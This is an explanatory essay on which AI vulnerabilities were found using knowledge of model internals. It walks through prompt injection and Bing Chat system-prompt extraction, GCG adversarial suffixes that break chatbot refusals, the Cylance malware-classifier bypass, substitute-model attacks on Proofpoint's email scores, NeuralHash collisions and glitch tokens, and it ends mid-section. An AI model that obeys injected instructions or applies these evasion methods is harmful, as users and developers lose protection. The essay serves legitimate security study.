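# When finding an AI vulnerability takes knowledge of the model's internals

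## The parts of an AI system, its flaws and the people who test it

An AI vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make an AI system do or reveal what its developer meant to prevent. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the internal numbers of small, freely downloadable models to compute strings of text that made those models answer requests they normally refuse. The strings also worked on the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Bard and, rarely, Claude. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed another vulnerability by putting an instruction in ordinary English into a passage that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had to translate. The model followed the instruction instead of translating the passage, as Willison (2022) recorded in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

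Between 2017 and 2026 people reported many flaws of both sorts, and others in the software around a model. The question is which of them could be found only by someone who understood how a model computes, and which were found by people with other skills or no particular skills. The answer matters to anyone deciding who should test a system before release, or trying to guess who will break it afterwards.

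### One request, from the keyboard to the reply

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise an incoming message and add the meeting it mentions to a calendar. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Before the model runs, a server checks the worker's account and assembles the input text. This text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer or the company running the service, followed by the worker's request.

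Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, shows what such instructions look like. Ars Technica reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) that Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print them. The lines that Willison (2023) copied include the internal name Sydney, an order not to disclose it, and a statement that the rules are "confidential and permanent". The Decoder, in *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, wrote only that Liu may have succeeded. That caution was fair, because a chatbot can make up a plausible set of rules.

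The model received the order to keep the rules secret and Liu's request to see them in the same stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many flaws in language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. It compares this problem with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command.

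The tokenizer then splits the assembled text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Someone who can alter the model's files can corrupt the tokenizer itself. An outsider can instead take a request the model would normally refuse and misspell it, encode it or write it in a less common language. The model may still interpret the request correctly but fail to refuse it, because its refusal training covered few of those forms.

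The tokens then pass into the model itself, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one user to the next. Vicuna-7B, one of the models that Zou and colleagues used, has about seven billion of them. The activations are the intermediate results for a given request, and they change with every input. Training sets the weights so that the model predicts its training text well. As a side effect, the weights store some passages nearly word for word, and a user can sometimes extract them. The training text is also open to attack. Publishers of large datasets often supply a list of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains behind those addresses and change what they serve.

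At the end of this arithmetic the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

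Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal, with a logit of 2, and one that opens an answer, with a logit of 0. At T = 1 the refusal has a probability of about 88%, so roughly one attempt in eight starts on the answer. At T = 0.5 the probability of refusal rises to about 98%. A model trained to refuse therefore does so only with some probability, and a user who can ask again gets another sample. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so the opening tokens also matter a good deal. Zou and colleagues found that a model that has started to agree tends to continue.

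Logits can also reveal details of a model's internals. Some services let customers set the temperature, add a bonus to chosen logits or read the resulting probabilities. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that the bonus setting can reveal the probabilities of individual tokens even when the service does not show them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers used queries of this general kind to work out the internal width of commercial models and, up to certain symmetries, the layer that produces the logits.

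Someone who has the weights can also use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Zou and colleagues tried to minimize L = −log p(target | input), where the target is an opening phrase that agrees to the request. They used the gradient of L to find replacement tokens that might lower it. Swapping a token is not a small change, so they then ran the model on a sample of these candidates and kept the one with the lowest L.

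One filter may check the office worker's request, and another may check the reply before it reaches the worker. Filters range from keyword lists to separate models that label text as harmful. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool filters too, and that a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

The assistant fetches the message through a tool. The model writes a call to the mail program, and ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A system that works in this loop is called an agent. The sender's words are now in the same text as the developer's and the worker's. If the message contains an instruction, such as to forward the rest of the inbox, the model may follow it and harm the worker, who did nothing unusual.

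The system also includes a lot of software with no learning in it, including the server, the libraries that load the model, the page that displays the reply and the database that stores old conversations. A missing permission check in this software can show one customer's conversations to another, whatever the model does. The model's output can also make an ordinary weakness serious, for instance when a program runs an unchecked command that the model wrote.

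Verma and colleagues sort these entry points by the access each requires. They call the user's input the widest attack surface and the one anybody can use. They think tampering with training data, activations or the tokenizer is more likely to come from an insider or an intelligence agency. That seems too confident for training data, since an outsider may be able to buy domains on a public list of training sources.

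### The classes of flaw

NIST's taxonomy, last updated in March 2025 by Vassilev and colleagues, is the usual reference for naming such attacks. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 preprints on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. They separate predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. They classify attacks on each kind by when in the system's life they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows.

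None of those headings is based on how people found the flaw, so a group of flaws found in the same way sometimes spans several headings.

| Class of flaw | What it is | Place in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Computed attacks | Inputs that a search or optimisation procedure produces to force a chosen output | Evasion, for predictive systems; optimisation-based direct prompting, for generative ones |
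| Training data extraction | Recovering passages of a model's training data from its outputs | Information extraction, a privacy compromise |
| Model stealing | Recovering a model's parameters or behaviour through its public interface | Model extraction, also a privacy compromise |
| Backdoors | Planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present | Backdoor poisoning and model poisoning |
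| Hand-written jailbreaks | Inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | Manual methods of direct prompting |
| Hand-written prompt injections | Text from a third party that the model reads as data and obeys as an instruction | Indirect prompt injection |
| Flaws in the surrounding software | Errors in servers, libraries, permissions and the handling of output | Mostly outside it |

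The taxonomy classifies both computed attacks on chatbots and hand-written jailbreaks as direct prompting, because both reach the model through the user's input and serve the same ends. However, they differ in how much knowledge of the model they require. A computed attack may require the model's weights and a large number of runs, while a person may find a jailbreak by hand in an evening of trying things. Some attacks fit neither group. Vassilev and colleagues also describe methods in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another, with no gradient and no human author.

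"Prompt injection" has a broader meaning in NIST's glossary than in the table. In the glossary, it covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a more trusted prompt, whether the text comes from the user or someone else. Liu's attack on Bing Chat was a prompt injection by NIST's definition, and the press called it one. By the table's narrower definition, it was closer to a jailbreak because Liu was the user.

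NIST's taxonomy only partly covers the last row of the table. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, but it covers what happens when an application trusts a model's output. Verma and colleagues also exclude cybersecurity exploits. Both choices are reasonable for works about learning systems, but anyone who counted discoveries from these two sources alone would miss much of what people with a background in software security find, and would overestimate how much knowledge of models matters.

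### The people who look for them

Some testers are ML-trained, meaning that their training or main work is in building or studying machine learning (ML) models. They are familiar with gradients and probabilities, and they can usually run a model of their own to experiment on. Others are security-trained, meaning that they learned to attack or defend software and networks. They tend to look for places where untrusted input reaches a program that can take actions, and they are likely to find the comparison with SQL injection obvious.

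Security engineers and machine-learning researchers do not always use the same terms. For example, a security engineer would call the theft of a model a breach of confidentiality, while the machine-learning literature classifies it under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues, whose affiliations include NIST's Computer Security Division, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British AI Security Institute, list unifying the terms as one of their aims.

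Many testers belong to neither profession. They include students, hobbyists and people who enjoy making a chatbot misbehave. In interviews, testers have named curiosity and fun among their motives.

People are easier to sort this way than discoveries, and a person's occupation alone does not show what a discovery required. For example, Goodside's job as a data scientist puts him closer to the ML-trained group than most, but the sentence he typed required no calculation.

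### From spam filters to chat windows

Vassilev and colleagues date early attacks on learned filters to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues and, separately, Lowd and Meek showed how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. Such a filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold, so a sender who knows or can guess the weights can add words that lower the total. Attacks that corrupted training data followed, in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct inputs that neural networks misclassified, and research on computed attacks then grew quickly.

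Criminals did not necessarily use the researchers' methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as deliberate attempts to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating which changes would fool the detector. One detector is thin evidence about attackers in general, but it is a reason not to assume that they use the most sophisticated method in the literature.

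Language models that follow written instructions further reduced the skill needed to find a flaw. Prompt injection was known before the public chatbots arrived. Preamble's paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's demonstration. If that is right, Goodside was not the first to find it, but his posts made the attack easy to copy. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a GPT-3 bot instructed to reply cheerfully to posts about remote work, and one of them got it to recite its instructions. The Decoder observed that the trick required no programming knowledge, and a headline in the AI Incident Database called the people doing it pranksters.

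When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, anyone with a browser could attack a much more capable model by typing, without a programming interface or a third party's bot in between, and could see at once whether the attack had worked. Liu obtained the new Bing's instructions the day after Microsoft unveiled it. These stories concern a handful of people and do not measure how fast the number of testers grew, but they show how few obstacles testers faced.

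## What it means for a discovery to need knowledge of internals

Liu got Bing Chat's instructions without seeing any of the model's weights, and his method didn't require him to know what a weight is. The first fact is about access, which is what a tester can see or change inside a system. The second is about knowledge, which is what the tester understands about how the system works. A tester can have either without the other, though people often treat them as one. Many people have a model's weights but can't do anything with them, and some who understand models very well can use only a chat window.

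A model's internals are everything between its input and its output: the tokenizer, the weights, the activations, the scores and the gradients.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the tester can see or do | Who often has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only (black-box access) | Send inputs and read the finished reply, or a label such as "spam" | Any user |
| Scores (score access) | Also read numbers behind the output, such as token probabilities | Customers of some programming interfaces, or anyone who finds the numbers in a log |
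| Fine-tuning interface | Send example texts on which the provider trains a private copy of the model, without receiving the weights | Paying customers of some providers |
| Weights and gradients (white-box access) | Run the model on one's own machine, read its activations and compute gradients | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model |
| Training data | Read or change the examples from which the model learns | Developers and, to a small extent, anyone who publishes web pages |

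The rows are not strictly ordered from least to most knowledge of internals. For example, an outsider can tamper with training data by buying one of its source domains without ever seeing a score.

Seeing a model's scores instead of only its labels can make an attack practical. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), from the security firm SpecterOps, describes a detector that returns either a label (normal or obfuscated) or the probability that a script is obfuscated. Suppose the detector flags everything above 0.5, and a tester's change lowers a script's probability from 0.93 to 0.81. A tester who sees the scores knows to keep the change and try another, but one who sees only labels gets the same label both times and can't tell that the change helped.

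Vendors do not fully control how much access a tester has. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022) points out that academic papers mostly assume the attacker knows a model's input features. That makes sense for images, whose features are their pixels. A malware detector's features are less obvious, but attackers can often recover them by reverse engineering the shipped program to work out what it does. Someone trained in security can therefore gain access to a model with skills that have little to do with machine learning.

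### Levels of knowledge

Three levels of knowledge are enough to sort most discoveries. Someone at the lowest level has used a model but has no idea how models work. Someone with a general picture knows that a model learns from examples and can pick up accidental patterns in them, that some features of an input affect the result more than others, and that a chatbot samples its replies. Many programmers know this much. Someone with a working knowledge of the mathematics can write down the quantity that training minimises, compute and interpret gradients, train a substitute model, or work out from the training procedure what the weights should look like.

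Ready-made tools make it harder to tell these levels apart. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) recommended that developers test their models with CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which are software packages that generate misleading inputs. A person can run such a package without being able to derive the calculation it performs. It seems fair to credit that person with only a general picture, at least until the package fails and someone has to work out why.

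Access without knowledge is common. Apple's image-matching model NeuralHash was on ordinary iPhones in 2021, but very few of their owners could have done anything with it. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* is an example of knowledge without access. It uses only model outputs to infer which base models OpenAI had used to make several of its instruction-following models. Some rare tokens cause GPT-3 models to behave strangely. A base model and the models made from it behave strangely in correlated ways, so the correlation served as a fingerprint. The method depends on understanding what further training leaves unchanged, but testing it didn't require the weights.

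### Five stages of a discovery

A finder may also need knowledge for one part of the work and not for the rest. It helps to separate five stages:

- noticing, when someone sees or suspects that something is wrong;
- carrying out, when someone produces the effect on purpose;
- proving, when someone shows that the effect is what they claim, and how often and on which systems it occurs;
- explaining, when someone works out why the system behaves this way;
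- repairing, when someone stops the behaviour without spoiling the rest of the system.

A Reddit user named TheChaos7777 asked ChatGPT to write one letter as many times as it could. After a long run of the letter, the output turned into what looked like the website of a French bulldog breeder, according to BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain*. Futurism tried other letters and also got strange text, but BGR's writer tried several and got nothing unusual. Noticing the effect and trying to reproduce it took no knowledge of models. Proving that the text came from the training data would have been much harder, because it would have required finding the same passage in a source the model had learned from. One Reddit user suggested that the model's instructions to avoid repetition caused the effect, and BGR could only guess whether OpenAI had already fixed it.

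### A counterfactual test

A finder's account can show what knowledge they used, but it is harder to establish whether they needed it. One test is whether a capable person without that knowledge would have reached each stage of the discovery with similar effort.

In that question, a capable person means someone with a relevant skill, such as breaking software, so the comparison is with an experienced security tester. Both people must have the same access, or the test would measure differences in access instead of knowledge. Similar effort is only approximate, but two or three times as many hours seems similar and a hundred times as many does not.

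Whether a discovery needs knowledge of internals also depends on how broadly one defines the flaw. Zou and colleagues computed strings of tokens that nobody would have thought of, so finding that one of those strings works required calculation. But people with no knowledge of gradients also found the broader flaw, that the model's refusals are unreliable, by writing ordinary sentences.

The best evidence on whether a discovery needed knowledge of internals is independent rediscovery, in which outsiders find the flaw before they could have read about it. Preamble and Goodside seem to have discovered prompt injection separately, and neither had GPT-3's weights. A single such case is strong evidence that the knowledge was unnecessary. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it was necessary, since few outsiders may have tried and people rarely publish their failures. Rediscovery after publication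 is also weak evidence, because the second finder already knows where to look.

Chance discoveries are also weaker evidence that a fault is easy to find without knowledge of the model's internals. If one of a chatbot's hundred million users stumbles on a fault, that person spent a few minutes, but the users together spent far more time than a specialist would have. The fault could be found without knowledge of internals, but a company might not have found it by hiring one person without that knowledge for a week.

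The test sometimes gives no answer, for example when nobody has tried without the knowledge, or when the finder had both backgrounds and used them together. The answer can also change over time. The security consultancy TrustedSec argues in *the defensive stack is exposed* that language models have sharply cut the time and skill needed to reverse-engineer security products, so a discovery that required a specialist in 2019 may not require one now.

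### Cylance's malware classifier

Cylance sold an antivirus product called PROTECT, which relied mainly on a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019), by the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber, showed how to mislead the network. It gave great weight to certain text strings typical of legitimate software, so a malicious program containing enough of them could pass as harmless. The researchers wrote "we are not AI experts", although they had long experience of getting past security products.

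Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, and its chief technology officer, Shahar Zini, learned about the model through ordinary security work. They bought a copy of the product, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), so the whole model was on a machine they controlled. The product's detailed log gave each file a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Patent filings and public talks described the general design. The program's code was obfuscated, but they could follow how it loaded the model and turned a file into numbers.

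The engine reduced each file to a vector x of 7,000 numbers, and three matrices turned the vector into a score:

s = f(C · f(B · f(A · x)))

Here A turns the 7,000 numbers into 256, B turns those into another 256, and C reduces them to one. f is a function such as tanh, which squeezes its input into a fixed range, and it may differ from step to step. This is quite an ordinary neural network, though Skylight Cyber took it for an approximation of one. The mistake did not hinder them, because they never used the mathematics to find the weakness.

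Someone with a working command of the mathematics could have calculated from the matrices which of the 7,000 numbers most affected a given file's score. Ashkenazy and Zini instead thought about what the engineers had done. They found a short list of known program families alongside the network, including a popular online game, which the engine used to override the network's verdict. They guessed that Cylance had added such families because the network had wrongly flagged them, and that later training might then have biased the network towards text from those programs. That guess required a general understanding of how classifiers go wrong and some experience of how companies fix products in a hurry.

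To prove the flaw, Skylight Cyber measured how the product scored altered files. It reported that modifying a copy of the hacking tool Mimikatz raised its score from −852 to 999, and that 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless with the most effective version of the modification. Vice gave about 84% for the same files. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center, which thought that on either figure the flaw would take little effort to exploit. Skylight Cyber also ran altered files on virtual machines with the product installed, to check that no other part of it stopped them.

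A patient tester with a hunch might have found this by trial and error, without opening up the program. The log displayed scores, and Skylight Cyber reported in September 2019 that text from many other games worked just as well. There is no sign that anyone did find it this way, and the hunch looks more obvious now than it would have then. The mathematics was clearly not needed, since the finders managed without it. An ML-trained person who could not read the program's code would have had the scores in the log but would not have reached the matrices.

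Repairing the flaw required a different kind of knowledge from finding it. Cylance distributed a patch on 21 July, three days after publication. It said the patch added controls against tampering to the part that reads files, strengthened the model to detect features with too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy doubted that retraining would be simple, because the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected retraining to be quick. In September Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not verify the company's claim to have fixed the enterprise edition. The CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution, because it regarded the flaw as an instance of a weakness common to machine-learning classifiers. It also warned that the same method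 of recovering features would probably work on other vendors' products.

### Proofpoint's email scores

The second case from 2019 took almost no reverse engineering. Proofpoint's email protection system scores incoming messages to decide which are unwanted, and it wrote these scores into the email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to the public vulnerability record, as reproduced by the tracking site Intruder, anyone who collected enough of these scores could build a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that scored better. Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that did this in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, which accompanied a DerbyCon talk on offensive security.

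The principle of such a copy is simple. The attacker has a set of emails x₁, x₂, … and the score s₁, s₂, … that the real system gave each one. Training then looks for a model g that makes the total error, for example

Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − sᵢ)²

as small as possible. If g comes close to the real system, a change that improves an email's score under g will probably improve its real score too. The attacker can try thousands of changes on g without sending a single message. SpecterOps notes that a substitute of this kind usually learns from less data than the original did, and from different data.

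Noticing the leak required a security tester's habit of reading headers and wondering what the numbers are for. The attack itself involved training a classifier on scored text, a standard exercise in machine learning that takes some practice beyond a general understanding of the subject, but much less than a researcher's expertise.

The counterfactual test is inconclusive here. A sender without a copy of the model could have varied emails one at a time and read the scores that came back. The record in AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, describes a system that scored each word, which would have made such trial and error easier. The copy probably saved a lot of work, but no one seems to have measured how much. The flaw's official severity rating was low, 3.7 out of 10, partly because exploiting it was considered complex.

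The finders' occupation also doesn't show whether the discovery needed knowledge of the model's internals. AVID calls them "ML researchers", while PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* places them at a company called Silent Break Security. Both descriptions may be fair, since the finders were interested in a leak, as an attacker would be, and used it the way a model-builder would.

### Apple's NeuralHash

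In 2021 Apple planned to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child sexual abuse material. The check used NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces an image to a 96-bit code, or hash. Small changes such as resizing should leave the hash the same, and different images should get different hashes. Two different images with the same hash are a collision, and an attacker might use collisions to get innocent pictures flagged.

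Security researchers had warned of this before anyone outside Apple had published the model. They needed to know only that a function that deliberately ignores small differences between images will sometimes ignore large ones too. On 18 August, a developer called Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had reverse-engineered the algorithm from iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). His instructions also covered how to get the files from a current Mac or iPhone system, OSnews reported. Here too, access was possible because the vendor had shipped the model to its customers. The name was apparently a pseudonym, so little is known about Ygvar's training, but the work was software work.

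Someone else, Cory Cornelius, produced a pair of images with the same hash, and 9to5Mac reported that the first deliberate collision came within hours of Ygvar's post. He must have had a method, because if the 96 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, a random image would match a chosen target about once in 2⁹⁶ attempts, or 8 × 10²⁸, far more than any computer could make. A person with the weights can use gradients to adjust the pixels until the hashes agree. This is the standard approach for people trained in computed attacks, although someone with a suitable software package might manage it with less training.

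The answer is different if any collision will do. Soon afterwards people found pairs of different images with the same hash in ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, and the company Roboflow catalogued them, as listed in wiert.me's *some links related to apples neuralhash algorithm as it was reverse engineered* (2021). Nobody had constructed these images, and finding them required the model, a large set of pictures and a program that compared hashes. So showing that collisions exist didn't require mathematics, though aiming one at a chosen image probably did.

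How much Cornelius proved is debatable. Apple replied that the version Ygvar had rebuilt was not the one it meant to use for detection. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concludes "Not much", because the collision was no surprise and left the situation much as it was. The demonstration established a flaw in a published model, but applying that finding to Apple's planned system remained an inference.

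As a fix, Roboflow's *apples csam neuralhash collision* proposed checking every match with a second, independent model. In its test, CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to words, connected the real photograph in the colliding pair with words about dogs and the artificial one with words such as "generated". With this second check, an attacker would have to fool both networks with one image, which should be considerably harder. The proposal requires a general understanding of why two separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, but no calculation.

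### Glitch tokens

In the three cases above, outsiders started with a security product and worked towards the model. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, of the AI safety research programme SERI-MATS, started with a model's internals, and their work led them to a chatbot. They were studying embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent its tokens. Training tends to give tokens with related meanings similar embeddings, so tokens can be grouped by the distance between their embeddings. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they looked for the token nearest the middle of each group and kept getting the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan".

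They first suspected that these tokens had unusually short embeddings, and that turned out to be wrong. What many of them shared was closeness to the average of the whole vocabulary,

c = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and N is 50,257. They did this work on GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose weights anyone can download. When a web search failed to explain the strings, they asked ChatGPT about them. It could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and wrote "distribute" instead. An OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family responded to some of the other strings with evasions or insults.

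After that, Rumbelow and Watkins didn't need the weights. OpenAI's models used the same vocabulary as GPT-2, so they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and discarded those it repeated correctly. Further checks with ChatGPT left 374, of which they judged about 133 truly strange. The rest were mostly fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT tended to complete.

An outsider could have run the same sweep at modest cost. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) relays an exploration of DeepSeek's models that found glitch tokens this way, by asking for each token back. This shows that the search can be carried out without the internals, but it came two years after the original post, so it leaves open whether anyone would have thought of the search without that post. People had probably already met the fault by accident. In the discussion under the LessWrong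 copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, one reader linked to a conversation in which ChatGPT users may have run into such a token weeks earlier. The creator of a Reddit bot called TPPStreamerBot recalled that an older text generator had once produced the bot's name in response to a username he had never publicly connected with it. Neither sighting led anyone to the pattern. Seeing it required knowing at least that models read text in tokens from a fixed list, which is part of the general picture of how models work.

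Explaining the tokens took web searches and a hypothesis about training data. After one reader of the post found the names on a public GitHub page, readers traced several of the strings to Reddit users who post consecutive numbers in a forum devoted to counting. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer's vocabulary came from a broader scrape of the web than the text that trained the models. Such usernames would then have received their own tokens, but the models would hardly ever have seen them.

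Rumbelow and Watkins said they had no good argument for why rarely seen tokens should gather near the average, which was a question for specialists. One commenter pointed out that GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Training therefore keeps adjusting the entries of tokens that never appear in the training text, to make the model less likely to predict them. The commenter warned that the clustering might be peculiar to GPT-2 for this reason. But another comment said that GPT-J, where Rumbelow and Watkins had also found the pattern, uses two separate matrices.

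Rumbelow and Watkins noted on 14 February 2023 that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although OpenAI's older models still misbehaved. But that June, GPT-4, a later model, could not repeat the token " davidjl", according to *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023). The token probably comes from the username of the counting forum's most prolific member, who had 163,477 posts.

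## Attacks computed by optimisation

Ashkenazy and Zini fooled Cylance's classifier without doing any calculation on its matrices. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the model's arithmetic instead to choose how to alter an input. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem, a search for the input that makes some number as large or as small as possible.

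### Images

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the problem for an image x and a false label t of the attacker's choosing. The attacker wants an image x′ that the network labels t and that differs from x as little as possible. A label is awkward to search for, because it gives no sign of getting closer until it flips. Szegedy and colleagues, who first noticed adversarial examples in image networks, therefore minimised a sum:

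c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss_t(x′)

The first term measures how far the image has moved. The second falls as the network comes closer to answering t, and c sets the balance between them. Both terms change smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixed the permitted changes in advance and looked for the worst of them:

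max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the error that training was meant to reduce. S might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The search computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises L, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and repeats.

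Tiny changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a colour image consists of 270,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the network's score for the correct label shifts by 0.01 on average for each unit of change in one of them. The smallest step an ordinary image file records is 1/255. Moving every number by that much in the direction that lowers the score would lower it by 270,000 × 0.01 / 255, or about 10.6, which is enough to overturn a confident classification. The 0.01 is illustrative, but Carlini and Wagner made a standard photograph classifier give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

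Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's three stronger attacks found an adversarial version of every test image, with or without the defence.

Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to trust the gradient search on images. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final errors for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, so an attacker seems to get much the same result wherever the search begins. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and compared this limit with cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks that they trained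 on the worst images the search could find still classified 89% of the attacked digits correctly, but only 46% of the attacked photographs.

People can't match this by hand, because they have no feel for changes they can't see and can't weigh 270,000 small effects at once. A program can also easily check whether the label is wrong and measure the size of the change. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that algorithms that need little computation broke the defences of image models far more effectively than any human could. People still had to choose the quantity to optimise and write the code, which took a working knowledge of the mathematics. The criminals who cropped and blurred their phishing pages didn't need that knowledge, but their changes didn't have to be invisible.

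### Text

Searching for an attack is much harder with text than with images, because a pixel can become one per cent brighter but no token is one per cent of the way from "dog" to "tax". The model turns tokens into embeddings, which can vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to compute attacks on the embeddings directly. But the resulting embeddings usually match no real tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

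Chatbots are easier to attack than text classifiers in one respect. An attack on a text classifier has to preserve the text's meaning, so earlier researchers often only swapped synonyms. A chatbot's developer wants it to refuse a harmful request however the user phrases it, so an attacker can add any nonsense to the request. Zou and colleagues built their attack largely from known techniques, and they suspect that nobody had done so earlier partly because researchers were still thinking about classifiers.

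Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens, called the suffix, after the request. L now measures how unlikely the model is to open its reply by agreeing. They note that people who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried asking for an agreeing opening, with modest success.

The gradient's contribution is a ranking of which replacements are worth trying. The program represents the token at each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the token in use. If the program treats those entries as though they could vary smoothly, it can compute how L would respond to each. Let g_a be the result for the current token a and g_b the result for another token b. Replacing a with b should then change L by roughly

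g_b − g_a

so a single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every replacement at every position. The estimates are rough, since swapping a token isn't a small change, but they are good enough for a shortlist.

A shortlist is necessary because there are too many possible replacements to test at every step. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace a single token. Zou and colleagues tested only 512 candidates from the shortlist at each step, or 256,000 over 500 steps, which is fewer than a full check of the first step alone would have required. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the search tests almost none of them and can't guarantee that it has found the best one.

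A small design change made GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt, an older method. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions together. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model runs and counted how many of 100 harmful strings each could make the model produce word for word. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's open chat model, GCG succeeded on 57 and AutoPrompt on 3. Someone who didn't know the earlier methods would have had little chance of making that improvement, although Zou and colleagues thought that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered the attack.

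Some of the results still depended on hand-writing. Where the suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one member of the team had 30 seconds per request to reword the readable part, and nearly all of the requests then succeeded. Although the search started from an arbitrary string, some of the computed suffixes resembled hand-written jailbreaks, with recognisable instructions for roughly what L measured.

### Transfer

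Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. The Carnegie Mellon team did not set out to test this kind of transfer on commercial chatbots. According to the university's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, their attack had already succeeded against Meta's open model when Zifan Wang decided to try it on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked. In terms of the five stages, computing the suffix required a model's weights and a working knowledge of gradients, but noticing that it transferred required only access to a chatbot.

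Zou and colleagues then measured how well suffixes transfer to commercial models. They computed suffixes on versions of Vicuna, and in one case also on Guanaco, another open model, and tested them with 388 harmful requests. The figures below are the percentages of those requests that each commercial model made a reasonable attempt to answer in 2023.

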